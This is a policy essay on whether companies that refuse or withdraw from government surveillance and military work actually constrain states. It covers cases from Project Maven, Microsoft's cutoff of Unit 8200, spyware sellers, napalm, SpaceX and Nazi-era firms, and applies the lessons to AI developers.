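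Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and others asked the surveillance court for permission to publish how many secret orders they received. In January 2014 the Justice Department agreed to let them report the numbers in wide bands, such as 0 to 999. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact figures and lost. Reports of these numbers can show a surge in demands, but not whether any demand was abusive or which companies fought it.

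Companies won in court, but their victories did not last. In 2016 an appeals court held that a warrant could not force Microsoft to hand over emails stored in Ireland. Congress reversed that result in March 2018. The unnamed data centre's 2022 victory lasted until Congress adopted the new definition in April 2024. In both cases a single company delayed the government by about two years or less, and the government needed a public vote in Congress to end the delay. Voters and journalists could at least see those votes, unlike the telegraph companies' arrangements with Forrestal.

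Encryption has lasted longest, because it limits what a company can hand over. Google encrypted the links between its data centres after the *Washington Post* reported in October 2013 that the NSA was tapping them. Apple's 2014 phone software left the company without a key to its customers' phones, which is why the FBI needed new software two years later. In 2016 WhatsApp finished encrypting the messages of a billion users so that only sender and recipient could read them. Competition probably helped, because once customers knew about the surveillance, a company could win them by offering better protection, which Qwest could not do in 2001.

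AI developers can copy this defence only in part. WhatsApp can deliver a message without reading it, but a model has to process the text of a request to answer it. Unless the model runs on the customer's own device or inside specially sealed hardware, a government could make the developer or its cloud host hand over what the customer wrote.

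## Withdrawal and replacement in cloud computing and surveillance software

A telephone company holds records that no rival can supply in full. Companies that sell cloud computing and surveillance software are easier to replace, and since 2018 several have publicly withdrawn from government work. Their customers usually found replacements, but the cost of switching varied considerably.

### Google and Project Maven

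The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use software to identify people and vehicles in drone video. Google worked on it under an 18-month contract. In June 2018, after months of employee protests, its executives told staff that they would not renew the contract. The Intercept (2018) reported that the work would continue until March 2019, and that Google had not promised to stay out of other military AI contracts.

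The Pentagon therefore had nine months to find someone else. Trajectory Magazine's *Google to Separate from Project Maven* forecast that the exit would hardly slow the military, because Microsoft and Amazon had already competed for Maven contracts and had met less resistance from their own workers. In March 2019, the month Google's contract ran out, Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019) reported that Anduril, a young defence company, had joined the project. By December, Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military and the police, was reportedly working on it as well, according to The Next Web (2019). Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* relayed a report that Microsoft and Amazon had also stepped in.

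Google did not leave completely either. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that the contractor taking over would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service.

The handover was messier than these reports suggest. Poulson, in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, doubts that Palantir and Anduril simply took over, since public records do not show what Amazon and Microsoft went on doing. Another newcomer, Rebellion Defense, reportedly failed at its part. The Pentagon later certified Palantir as the only possible supplier of the Maven Smart System, on the grounds that competing systems fell short and that the work involved dozens or even hundreds of further data integrations. In 2018 several companies could have taken Google's place. A few years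 later, by the Pentagon's own account, nobody could take Palantir's. (This is the system from which the Pentagon had to remove Claude in 2026.)

Google's objection to military work lasted about four years. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the AI principles it had published after the Maven protests. By December 2022 it had a share of the successor contract. In February 2025 it deleted its pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. After agreeing in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models on classified systems, Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Willing rivals had not kept Google in Maven in 2018, but they now gave it a justification for continuing military work. Fortune pointed out that the company could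 argue it was hardly alone, since OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms.

### Face recognition for the police

Over four days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies withdrew from selling face recognition to the police. IBM told Congress that it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition altogether. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, then extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft announced that it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress regulated it. Five years later, Congress had not passed such a law.

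The three companies withdrew almost together, as suppliers with a common outlook might, but most police forces lost nothing. Microsoft had not been selling them face recognition, and they bought it mainly from specialists that went on selling, such as NEC of Japan, Idemia of France and Clearview AI of New York. Clearview, a start-up, had copied billions of photographs from websites without asking the people in them. It also offered a searchable collection of strangers' faces, which the big companies would not, so their withdrawal left the market to a less scrupulous seller.

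The announcements drew attention to the technology, but it was journalists and lawyers who revealed particular abuses. Detroit police, for example, had arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he did not commit, after a false match by software that none of the three companies had supplied.

### Who sells surveillance AI across borders

The three withdrawals concerned American companies, and any government can buy abroad. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) compiled international sales of surveillance AI, chiefly face recognition. They started from the sources behind a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report, then searched the websites and press coverage of every firm it named and of 2,878 surveillance-AI companies listed in a financial database. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing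 ones. China accounted for 250 of them and the United States for 215.

Some countries trade a lot, so Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other advanced products such as robots and genomics equipment. After they adjusted for distance and the size of economies, China was no more likely than other countries to export the other products. On this comparison, it was 47 percentage points more likely to export surveillance AI. Its surveillance AI sales also leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies, by 22 points relative to its other exports, with a standard error of about 10. The equivalent American figure was close to zero.

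Some governments seem to buy the technology to control unrest. In autocracies and weak democracies, a year with unrest one standard deviation above normal was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a deal to buy it from China. No such rise appeared before the unrest, in mature democracies, or in purchases from the United States. The estimate is barely distinguishable from zero, so it is suggestive at best.

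Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had banned some sales of this kind, starting in 2018. These bans could have pushed autocracies towards Chinese firms. But when Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis on deals made before 2018, they found that China's exports already leaned towards autocracies, though less strongly. American exports leaned, if anything, further towards mature democracies than they did later.

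The same data suggest that any one country's refusal to sell would achieve little. Autocracies and weak democracies among the hundred largest economies made an average of 8.5 deals each, about 2.2 with Chinese firms and 0.8 with American ones. Nearly two-thirds were therefore with sellers from other countries. The data cover only announced deals and may miss some that secret police forces wanted to keep secret, although the researchers found that companies do issue press releases about sales to repressive governments.

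Refusal by one set of sellers might still matter if it denied a government the better product, but there is little evidence on the effects. When autocracies and weak democracies bought Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest, the quality of their elections declined. The estimate for purchases from the United States is similar in size but less certain. Beraja and colleagues treat both the purchases and the decline as results of a government tightening its control, and do not claim that one caused the other. They also report that only 1 of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 light importers, but with so few countries the gap could easily be due to chance.

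### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, began moving intercepted material into Azure, Microsoft's cloud, after its commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021. The unit used Azure to store and replay phone calls of the whole Palestinian population of Gaza and the West Bank, with up to 8,000 terabytes of them in a Dutch data centre, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carried the Guardian's reporting.

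In May 2025, responding to complaints, Microsoft (2025) described its relationship with the Israeli defence ministry as a standard commercial one, bound by its terms of service, and said it had found no evidence that the ministry was breaking them. The Guardian and two Israeli publications revealed the call archive on 6 August. Microsoft then hired a law firm to investigate, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

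Microsoft had been hosting the archive without looking inside it. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith conceded that some of the Guardian's sources had information that the company could not access because of its customer privacy commitments. The investigators worked only from Microsoft's own records, such as its accounts and emails, which The Decoder called a major gap. A hospital would want the same privacy from its cloud supplier, but it also meant that Microsoft learned from a newspaper what its customer was doing.

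Unit 8200 moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, about seven weeks before Microsoft's cut-off. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to use Amazon Web Services instead, but neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper, so the destination remains unconfirmed. Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* also described the military as prepared, and Lawfare cited Israeli officials who told local media that they had backed everything up.

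Israeli authorities had probably not backed up everything they kept in Microsoft's cloud. In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported on a filing in the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of taking part in the attack of 7 October 2023. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had given the FBI six recordings of phone calls. It later told the FBI that Israeli authorities could not open the originals because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them in September 2025. The defence is using this to challenge the recordings. Microsoft's refusal therefore did harm the Israeli state, but the known harm was to a criminal case rather than to the surveillance that Microsoft objected to.

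The withdrawal was narrow. Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, confirms that the company still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI, including translation. Microsoft now reviews national security contracts more strictly before signing them and has added a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. It judged the programme against its own terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It did not rule on whether the programme broke Israeli or international law, so its finding alone does not establish state misuse.

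### Contracts that forbid withdrawal

Microsoft was free to cut the unit off partly because it had lost the competition for Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's main cloud contract. Amazon and Google won it, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* explains that Nimbus regulates how the government may use those two companies' servers, which are in Israel, and that it does not cover Microsoft.

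Documents leaked to the Guardian revealed the Nimbus terms. Extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describe a ban on suspending or withdrawing service, even if an Israeli agency breaks the companies' terms of service. The ban covers security services and military units as well as civilian ministries. Israeli officials wanted it because they expected that staff, shareholders or foreign courts might press the companies to pull out. The contract runs for an initial seven years from 2021, according to a +972 Magazine article reposted by Jews for Justice for Palestinians.

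A second clause concerns foreign court orders. An American court can order Google or Amazon to hand over a customer's data and forbid them to tell the customer. The same +972 article, as republished by The Wire, describes a coded warning in which the company must pay the Israeli government a sum in shekels made up of the dialling code of the country demanding the data, followed by zeros. An American order (+1) would lead to a payment of 1,000 shekels. Both companies deny evading any legal obligation.

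Commentators disagree about how much the Nimbus contract protects Israel. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre in Jerusalem, argued that Nimbus gives only an illusion of control, because it is bound by the companies' acceptable-use clauses and the authority to switch services off "still rests in California". The leaked contract is better evidence about the clauses, and The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) had already reported that Google's general terms did not govern the deal. The institute has a stronger point about the companies' ability to stop the service, since Google and Amazon run the software. But stopping it would breach their contract and expose them to whatever damages an Israeli court chose to award, whereas Microsoft was enforcing its contract.

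A supplier has to refuse such a contract before signing, when it knows least about what it will end up providing. In 2021 neither Google nor Amazon was yet selling large language models through its cloud. Their promise not to withdraw services over misuse also covers any AI services they have added to Nimbus since then.

If the Nimbus terms cover Unit 8200's archive and the unit did move it to Amazon, the unit replaced a provider that could withdraw with one that had promised not to. Other governments could follow this example. The Pentagon seeks a similar result with its "any lawful use" clause, which removes the limits that a company might cite as a reason to leave.

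### From one cloud supplier to four

A government can also protect itself by buying from more companies. In 2017 the Pentagon launched the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a plan to move its scattered data into one company's cloud for up to ten years and $10 billion. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019. Amazon sued, alleging that President Trump had turned the award against it out of hostility to its founder, Jeff Bezos. In July 2021 the Pentagon cancelled the contract, saying that after long delays it no longer met the military's needs (Nix and Capaccio 2021).

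Amazon's lawsuit, a commercial dispute, held up a major military project for over a year and a half, much longer than Google's and Microsoft's refusals on ethical grounds delayed their customers.

The replacement was the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, or JWCC. Euronews (2021) noted that the Pentagon was following private companies, which often split their cloud work to avoid dependence on one seller. According to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft, Amazon to Split Contract as $10 Billion Deal Canceled*, the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, John Sherman, believed that only Microsoft and Amazon could then meet its requirements. The Pentagon offered work to other companies if they could qualify, which let it sign with four companies seventeen months later, adding Google and Oracle. Copp and O'Brien (2022) put the total at $9 billion and reported that the cloud would carry unclassified,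 secret and top-secret data.

JWCC's payment terms shift power towards the buyer. According to HSToday, each company's contract has a $9 billion ceiling, but the Pentagon committed no money at the outset and pays only as it places orders. Under JEDI, one company would have held all the work, and the Pentagon could have punished a refusal only by ending the contract and starting again. Under JWCC, it owes none of the four companies any particular order, so it can send the next one to a competitor without cancelling anything or giving a reason. A company that suspected punishment would have as little evidence to show a judge as Qwest's former chief executive did.

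The size of the market also gives vendors a reason to behave well. Unclassified Pentagon spending on cloud services reached $4.4 billion in the 2022 fiscal year, more than double the 2019 figure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon to Build Pentagon Cloud*.

Each company keeps more leverage over the work it already hosts, because moving that work is slow, as the Pentagon later found with Claude.

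### Spyware, the market with the most sellers

Commercial spyware takes over a phone, copies its messages, location and calls, and can switch on the microphone. Dozens of companies have sold it. Feldstein and Kot (2023), in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, counted 74 governments that contracted between 2011 and 2023 for spyware or for digital forensics tools, which extract data from seized devices. Of these, 44 were autocracies and 30 were democracies, and 56 had bought from firms based in Israel or connected to it. Tech Newsday's *Amnesty International warns against sale of spyware* (2023) later put the figure from Carnegie's database at 75 or more, nearly 40 per cent of the world's countries.

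The number of buyers is a better guide than the market's size in dollars, which is usually estimated at $12 billion a year. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found no rigorous source for that estimate, which Feldstein and Kot also quote.

The Italian company Hacking Team was an early leader in surveillance software. In 2015 an intruder published its internal files, which showed sales to governments such as Sudan's and Ethiopia's, and the next year Italy revoked its general export licence. By then governments could buy from NSO Group of Israel, whose Pegasus spyware became the best-known product of its kind. A new owner renamed Hacking Team Memento Labs in 2019, and in 2025 researchers at the security company Kaspersky found its new spyware, Dante, in use.

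NSO has sometimes cut customers off. It reportedly ended its service to Saudi Arabia after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018 and resumed it within months. NSO had several Israeli competitors that could have taken the business.

The United States criticized commercial spyware but also bought it. *How the Global Spyware Industry Spiraled Out of Control*, a New York Times investigation carried by Reader Supported News, found that the Drug Enforcement Administration used Graphite, made by the Israeli firm Paragon, and that the CIA had bought Pegasus for the government of Djibouti. FBI officials pushed to use Pegasus in criminal cases before the bureau dropped the idea.

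In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put the Israeli spyware firms NSO and Candiru on a trade blacklist, which stops American companies from selling them technology without a licence. In March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatens national security or that foreign governments have used to abuse human rights. In 2024 the Treasury froze the assets of people and companies behind Intellexa, a European-based spyware seller.

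These measures hurt particular sellers. NSO struggled with debt, and a plan to sell its technology to the American defence contractor L3Harris collapsed after the White House objected. The measures had less effect on the whole market, because buyers moved to other companies. Google's threat analysts, who track the sellers because spyware attacks Google's products, concluded in *Buying Spying* that companies will keep making spyware as long as governments want to buy it. Paragon, which had presented itself as the ethical alternative, was one of the companies that gained, and it signed a $2 million contract with the US immigration agency ICE in 2024.

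In January 2025 WhatsApp announced that Paragon's spyware, Graphite, had targeted about 90 WhatsApp users, including an Italian journalist. Paragon ended its contracts with Italy and later took the unusual step of saying publicly that it had done so because the government turned down its offer to help find out who had targeted the journalist. Italian officials disputed this and said the two sides had agreed to part. Italy lost one supplier but has several spyware makers of its own, including Memento.

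Sanctions restrained sellers only while an administration wanted them to, and by the start of 2026 Washington had loosened its policy. ICE had lifted the Biden administration's pause on the Paragon contract, American investors had bought control of NSO, and the Treasury had taken three people linked to Intellexa off its sanctions list.

Most of what the public knows about spyware comes from people outside the companies: the hacker who broke into Hacking Team, WhatsApp's engineers, and researchers at Amnesty International and the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab who examined victims' phones. Dozens of firms sold spyware, but this did little to raise the chance that one would expose a customer, because a firm that did so would lose its other customers.

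### The withdrawals compared

| Case | Speed of replacement | Loss of quality for the state | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google leaves Maven, 2018–19 | Another contractor by the month Google's contract ended | Unclear; one newcomer reportedly failed | Google's part in the programme, before it withdrew |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stop selling face recognition to the police, 2020 | Immediate; most forces already used other sellers | Little or none | The companies' objections, but no specific abuse |
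| NSO cuts off Saudi Arabia, 2018 | Months, when NSO itself resumed | A temporary loss of Pegasus | The cut-off and its reversal, through later press reports |
| Paragon ends its Italian contracts, 2025 | Not public; domestic sellers available | Not public | The targeting of a journalist, through WhatsApp, and then Paragon's version of the break |
| Microsoft cuts off Unit 8200, 2025 | Data moved out within days of the first article, seven weeks before the cut-off | Originals of some recordings out of reach | The call archive, through the press, before Microsoft acted |

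## When suppliers are few: defence contractors

Governments that lost a cloud or spyware supplier could usually find another. The Pentagon can't replace its submarine builders, and for some weapons it has only one or two companies to choose from. If refusal works better when a state cannot switch suppliers, we would expect American defence contractors to have restrained their government more than telephone or cloud companies did.

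But a company that depends on a single customer may rarely refuse. In the earlier model, a sole supplier that refuses only a third of the time stops the state about as often as five independent suppliers that each refuse 80 per cent of the time.

### From 51 companies to 5

The American defence industry shrank in the 1990s, when military budgets fell after the Cold War. According to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, which sell directly to the government, dropped from 51 to 5, leaving Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. That figure comes from a 2002 commission and covers one decade of mergers, while the department's counts by type of weapon run to 2020.

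| American prime contractors for | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Tactical wheeled vehicles | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Helicopters and other rotary-wing aircraft | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategic missiles | 3 | 2 | 2 |
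| Torpedoes | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Most of the fall had happened by 1998, though the number of shipbuilders and makers of tracked vehicles kept shrinking. The launch row lists only Boeing and Lockheed Martin. It omits SpaceX, the industry's most important newcomer, whose partly reusable rockets were already carrying military satellites.

Newcomers are rare because weapons programmes take years and new ones rarely start. A company that loses one competition may not be able to afford to keep its designers until the next one. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, adds that a shipyard able to build submarines costs billions of dollars, and that newcomers need expert knowledge of the Pentagon's contracting rules. About 52 per cent of the Pentagon's contract spending in 2021 went to contracts with at least two bidders, but the share for major weapons and electronic equipment is usually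 between 15 and 40 per cent.

### Dependence in both directions

The Pentagon is often the only customer for what these companies make. A yard that builds nuclear submarines can't offer them to someone else if the Navy stops buying. The government also influences how large a contractor can grow. In February 2022, Lockheed Martin dropped its plan to buy Aerojet Rocketdyne after the Federal Trade Commission sued to block it.

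The contractor's hold over the Pentagon comes largely from technical data. Under the usual rules, whoever paid to develop each separable component gets the stronger rights to its designs and software. If taxpayers paid to develop most of a vehicle but the contractor paid for a few parts, the Pentagon can give a rival the drawings for everything except those parts. Officials call this "Swiss cheese" data rights. A rival usually can't maintain or upgrade the vehicle without the missing drawings, so the Pentagon keeps going back to the original maker for decades.

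Buying commercial products makes this worse. Since 2011 they have accounted for more than 88 per cent of the Pentagon's new contract awards, and commercial sellers seldom hand over detailed designs. AI developers sell on similar terms, so a customer that receives a model does not get the data and methods another company would need to keep developing it.

A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, and the seller gains power once the buyer's work depends on its product. The Department of Defense advises its buyers to negotiate data rights while several companies are still bidding, and to divide systems into modules with published interfaces so that another vendor can replace a single part. Pentagon officials followed the same logic in 2026 when they put several AI models on their networks and demanded an "any lawful use" clause in every contract.

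### What contractors have used their leverage for

The department worries that companies with this much power over it charge more, innovate less and perform worse. But the studies it reviewed found no strong link between consolidation and higher programme prices, perhaps partly because a lone buyer can bargain hard too.

The department's review covers competition, so it might not mention a contractor that refused work on grounds of conscience. Such refusals do seem rare among the large weapons makers, though, because people who object to making weapons mostly work elsewhere. Anthropic's objections were unusual even among AI companies, and a government would expect fewer from a missile company.

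Objections came more often from companies for which weapons were a sideline. In 1985 the Army was seeking companies to make components for its first new nerve-gas weapons in 16 years. Keller (1985), in *The Bidding to Make Poison Gas*, reported that it had $1.5 billion to spend but that most companies shunned the business, at least partly because they feared lawsuits. A gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people the previous December, and companies wanted to know who would pay if something similar happened to them.

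In 1990, the two main American makers of a chemical the Army needed for nerve-gas shells refused to sell it for that purpose, a clearer case of conscience, or at least company policy. The Army had no third company to turn to and was stuck, as the case for few suppliers predicts. It's impossible to know how long the refusal would have held, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that June to stop making chemical weapons. Congress had funded the shells, so the companies were obstructing a contested policy rather than an abuse.

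### Dow Chemical and napalm

In 1965 the Air Force wanted a new formulation of napalm, a thickened fuel that sticks to whatever it burns, for use in Vietnam, and Dow Chemical won a contract to supply it. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, other manufacturers stopped making napalm after protests and bad publicity. By about 1968 Dow described itself as the only one left, which meant the government relied on a single supplier.

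Dow could easily have afforded to stop selling napalm. Time's *Ire Against Fire* put Dow's napalm sales for the year to date at $5.17 million, less than half of one per cent of its total sales, and the number of employees involved at about 100 of 35,000. In an oral history held by the Science History Institute, Ned Brandt, who ran Dow's public relations, recalled 226 major campus disturbances over napalm within three years. The share of Americans who had heard of the company rose from 38 per cent before the protests to more than 90 per cent afterwards.

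The protests seem to have cost Dow little money. Richard Long, its communications director in 1990, told Holmes (1990) that no customer had left over napalm and that the company could still recruit good people. He also said Dow had felt a patriotic duty to support government policy. Anti-war organisers lectured the board on 6 May 1968 about what napalm did to people, but the board voted to renew the contract.

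Dow stopped making napalm in 1969, but accounts differ on why. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm (1967-1969)* says that Dow bid to continue and lost in June, and leaves open whether the protests had anything to do with it. *Napalm Burned at City Hall*, in the Californian newspaper the Beachcomber, says Dow gave up the contract because of the publicity. Both could be true if Dow deliberately bid too high, which would have let it leave without offending the Pentagon or its own patriotic employees, but no document shows that it did.

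The board's vote the year before is evidence against a deliberate exit, and so is Dow's silence when the contract ended. A company that had quit to save its reputation would probably have said so. Time's *Dow Drops Napalm* reported that the contract had expired in May without most people noticing, and that students at Notre Dame had since locked up a Dow recruiter in protest at a product the company no longer made.

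The Air Force kept getting napalm, whatever Dow intended. Science for the People's *Who Are the Mad Bombers?* lists a contract that American Electric, of La Mirada, California, received on 11 July 1969 for more than 4.5 million pounds of napalm loaded into bomb cases. Replacing Dow had taken about two months. In October, American Electric won another contract, worth $9.2 million, for firebombs filled with napalm. Protesters followed the contract to nearby Long Beach that December, but the company they were now trying to shame was much less well known than Dow.

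The number of suppliers would have been misleading in this case. The government had only one source of napalm in 1968 but replaced it quickly, because napalm is easy to make and another company could start from almost nothing. A submarine yard, by contrast, is hard to replace. For AI, the number of frontier developers today matters less than how soon another company, or a government running an open-weight model, could do the same job well enough.

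### SpaceX and Ukraine

SpaceX has more leverage over governments than any other modern contractor, and one man, Elon Musk, controls it. Its satellite internet service, Starlink, became essential to Ukraine's army within months of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and no other company offered anything comparable.

Musk's best-known use of that power was at first misreported. In September 2023 the *Washington Post* published an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. According to the extract, Musk had told engineers in 2022 to switch off coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on. He wrote that he had refused an urgent request to extend it to Sevastopol because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction, and the newspaper amended the extract.

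In July 2025, Reuters reported a separate episode. Three people familiar with the order said Musk had SpaceX cut coverage in areas including part of the Kherson region in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukrainian troops lost contact with their drones, and an attempt to surround Russian forces at Beryslav failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

In the Crimean case Musk declined to provide something new, but if Reuters is right about Kherson, he withdrew a service from soldiers who were using it in battle. Neither case involved state misuse, because Ukraine was fighting an invader on its own territory. Musk was judging how far a war should go, though no voter, court or legislature in either country had asked him to.

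Musk also used his position to argue over who should pay for Ukraine's Starlink service. In September 2022 SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not keep paying for the service, which it expected to cost nearly $400 million over the next year. When CNN reported this in October, Musk said that SpaceX would go on paying.

The Pentagon responded by buying back some control over where Starlink worked. It signed a contract for the service in Ukraine in June 2023, and the *New York Times* reported that the terms let the Pentagon decide where several hundred new terminals would work. The Israeli government's Nimbus contract with Google and Amazon is similar. When a state finds out how much it depends on a supplier's goodwill, it tries to remove that dependence in the next contract.

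### The Dragon threat

On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel over a budget bill, President Trump suggested saving money by ending Elon Musk's government contracts. Musk answered that SpaceX would start decommissioning Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. He took this back within hours.

NASA had tried to avoid depending on a single supplier by paying Boeing to build a second spacecraft, Starliner. On Starliner's first crewed flight, in 2024, thrusters failed and helium leaked, and its two astronauts eventually came home in a SpaceX Dragon. Paying two developers does not protect a government if only one succeeds.

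Officials started looking for ways to depend less on SpaceX. The *Washington Post* reported that NASA and the Pentagon had urged Blue Origin, Rocket Lab and Stoke Space to speed up work on rival rockets and spacecraft. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the administration also reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that it could not do without most of them.

SpaceX's strength therefore did check the government in one respect. A president who threatened to punish a critic through his company's contracts found that doing so would mostly hurt NASA and the armed forces. Anthropic, which had close rivals, was not spared. An indispensable supplier can quarrel with a president and survive, which gives critics who run such companies some protection from official retaliation.

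Citizens benefit much less from a supplier's leverage, because the owner alone decides how to use it. Musk used his to defend his company and to limit a war as he saw fit. He could have used it to object to domestic surveillance, but there is no public sign that he did. Although Musk had more power than any other owner to insist on limits, his AI company, xAI, reportedly accepted roughly the same Pentagon deal as Google, a supplier that officials could have replaced.

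### Refusal under a dictatorship

In a democracy, a contractor that refuses a government's demands risks its revenue. Under a dictatorship, it cannot count on the courts to protect it, and its managers may fear imprisonment. Historians disagree about how free firms in Nazi Germany were to refuse.

Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, argued that private ownership of industry remained real in Nazi Germany. Rationing and licensing limited firms, but managers still had wide scope to choose what to produce and where to invest. Even for war-related projects, the state generally respected freedom of contract and offered firms several kinds of contract instead of using force. On this view, a firm that disliked every offer could usually decline without being punished.

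In his October 2008 lecture *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, the historian Peter Hayes called these claims half-truths. He agreed that the regime preferred inducements, but said businessmen also remembered what had happened to those who resisted. In 1933 the state forced the sale of the Junkers aircraft company. In 1934 it compelled private companies to pay for a new synthetic-fuel producer, Brabag. In 1937 it took the Salzgitter iron-ore fields from the steel companies for a state enterprise, the Hermann-Göring-Werke.

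Scherner observed that the regime seldom used such force after 1936–37. Hayes replied that it no longer needed to, because firms had learned the lesson. He wrote that, by Scherner's reasoning, nobody need have worried about nuclear weapons during the Cold War, since nobody had used one after Nagasaki. He cited a memorandum of an October 1938 meeting of industrialists. Hermann Göring had demanded another billion Reichsmarks in export earnings and threatened to appoint a commissioner with power to seize whole sectors of business. The memorandum's author, apparently the head of Germany's largest steel company, thought the state would expropriate the industrialists if their performance did not satisfy it.

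Most managers worried more about competitors than about nationalisation. When the chemical company IG Farben was slow to expand its output of synthetic fibres, the state responded by backing five new regional producers with quasi-public finance. In 1940 Farben executives urged their chairman to join an aluminium project in Norway because otherwise the Hermann-Göring-Werke might take the opportunity. This is the "someone else will do it" excuse from the mouse experiments, except that here the government could create the competitor itself.

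The same fear pushed companies into persecution. During 1937 and 1938 German banks financed "Aryanization", the transfer of Jewish businesses to non-Jewish owners. Hayes found that they did so more zealously because they thought the state might set up its own company to do it. He also doubts that IG Farben would have agreed to build its synthetic-rubber plant at Auschwitz if its leaders had not feared losing their monopoly.

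The state could also hurt a company without seizing anything. Early in 1939 an official in Berlin refused the chemical firm Degussa permits and materials for two plants it badly wanted, and did not relent until 1942. Degussa concluded that it had lost its lead in both products to rivals that were more in favour. Hayes does not present this as a penalty for disobedience, but any manager thinking of refusing a contract would have known that the same officials allocated steel.

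Some companies could not refuse the state because their own managers were divided. When Degussa and IG Farben were running short of cash in 1938 and 1939, their chairmen tried to cut spending on new plants but failed, because several division heads had state funding and cared more about expanding. A chief executive today could face the same difficulty with a government sales division that brings in much of the revenue.

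Buchheim and Scherner (2009) responded to Hayes in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, published in the same issue of the German Historical Institute's bulletin. In *Fascism and Capitalism*, Bauerkämper (2022) drew on both sides, arguing that private property and entrepreneurial freedom survived but that the regime changed what counted as a rational business decision.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Both accept that firms sometimes declined projects, mainly for commercial reasons such as avoiding excess capacity. Hayes also allows that his opponents may be right about fairly small firms. That would make sense if the regime could turn to other firms when a small one refused, whereas a refusal by one of a few giants would have obstructed its plans. Small firms would then have had more freedom to refuse, but their refusals would have done little to hinder the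 regime.

In 1937 the large steel companies jointly opposed the loss of the Salzgitter ore fields, until Göring threatened to use the laws against economic sabotage on any company leader who obstructed him.

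## Can rival developers hold a common line, and should they?

Göring ended the steel companies' joint opposition by threatening any leader who obstructed him. A democratic government can make fewer threats, but it can offer one supplier the contract the others turned down.

If five developers decide separately and each refuses a state's request 80 per cent of the time, all five refuse only about a third of the time, as in the earlier model. If they decided as a group with the same odds, the state would in effect face a single supplier and would be refused 80 per cent of the time. No company could then justify agreeing on the grounds that a rival would do the work anyway.

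### Why a common line breaks

Suppose a contract is worth 200 to any company that signs it, but signing loses the company staff and reputation worth 50. Suppose also that the companies are fairly conscientious, and each would give up 180 to keep the state from getting the service at all. With these invented numbers, a company that is sure its rivals will refuse does better by refusing (180) than by signing (150). But if any rival signs, the state gets the service regardless, so refusing is worth nothing and signing is still worth 150.

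The company should therefore refuse only if it sees at least an 83 per cent chance that every rival will also refuse. With one rival, it needs 83 per cent confidence in that rival. With four rivals who decide independently, it needs about 96 per cent confidence in each. A common line is harder to maintain in a larger group, even when every member wants to maintain it.

A company that cares more about the money than about stopping the state will sign even if it trusts every other company to refuse. Better information can reassure companies that want to refuse, but it won't change that company's decision, and the state needs only one such company.

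### Letters, briefs and contracts in 2026

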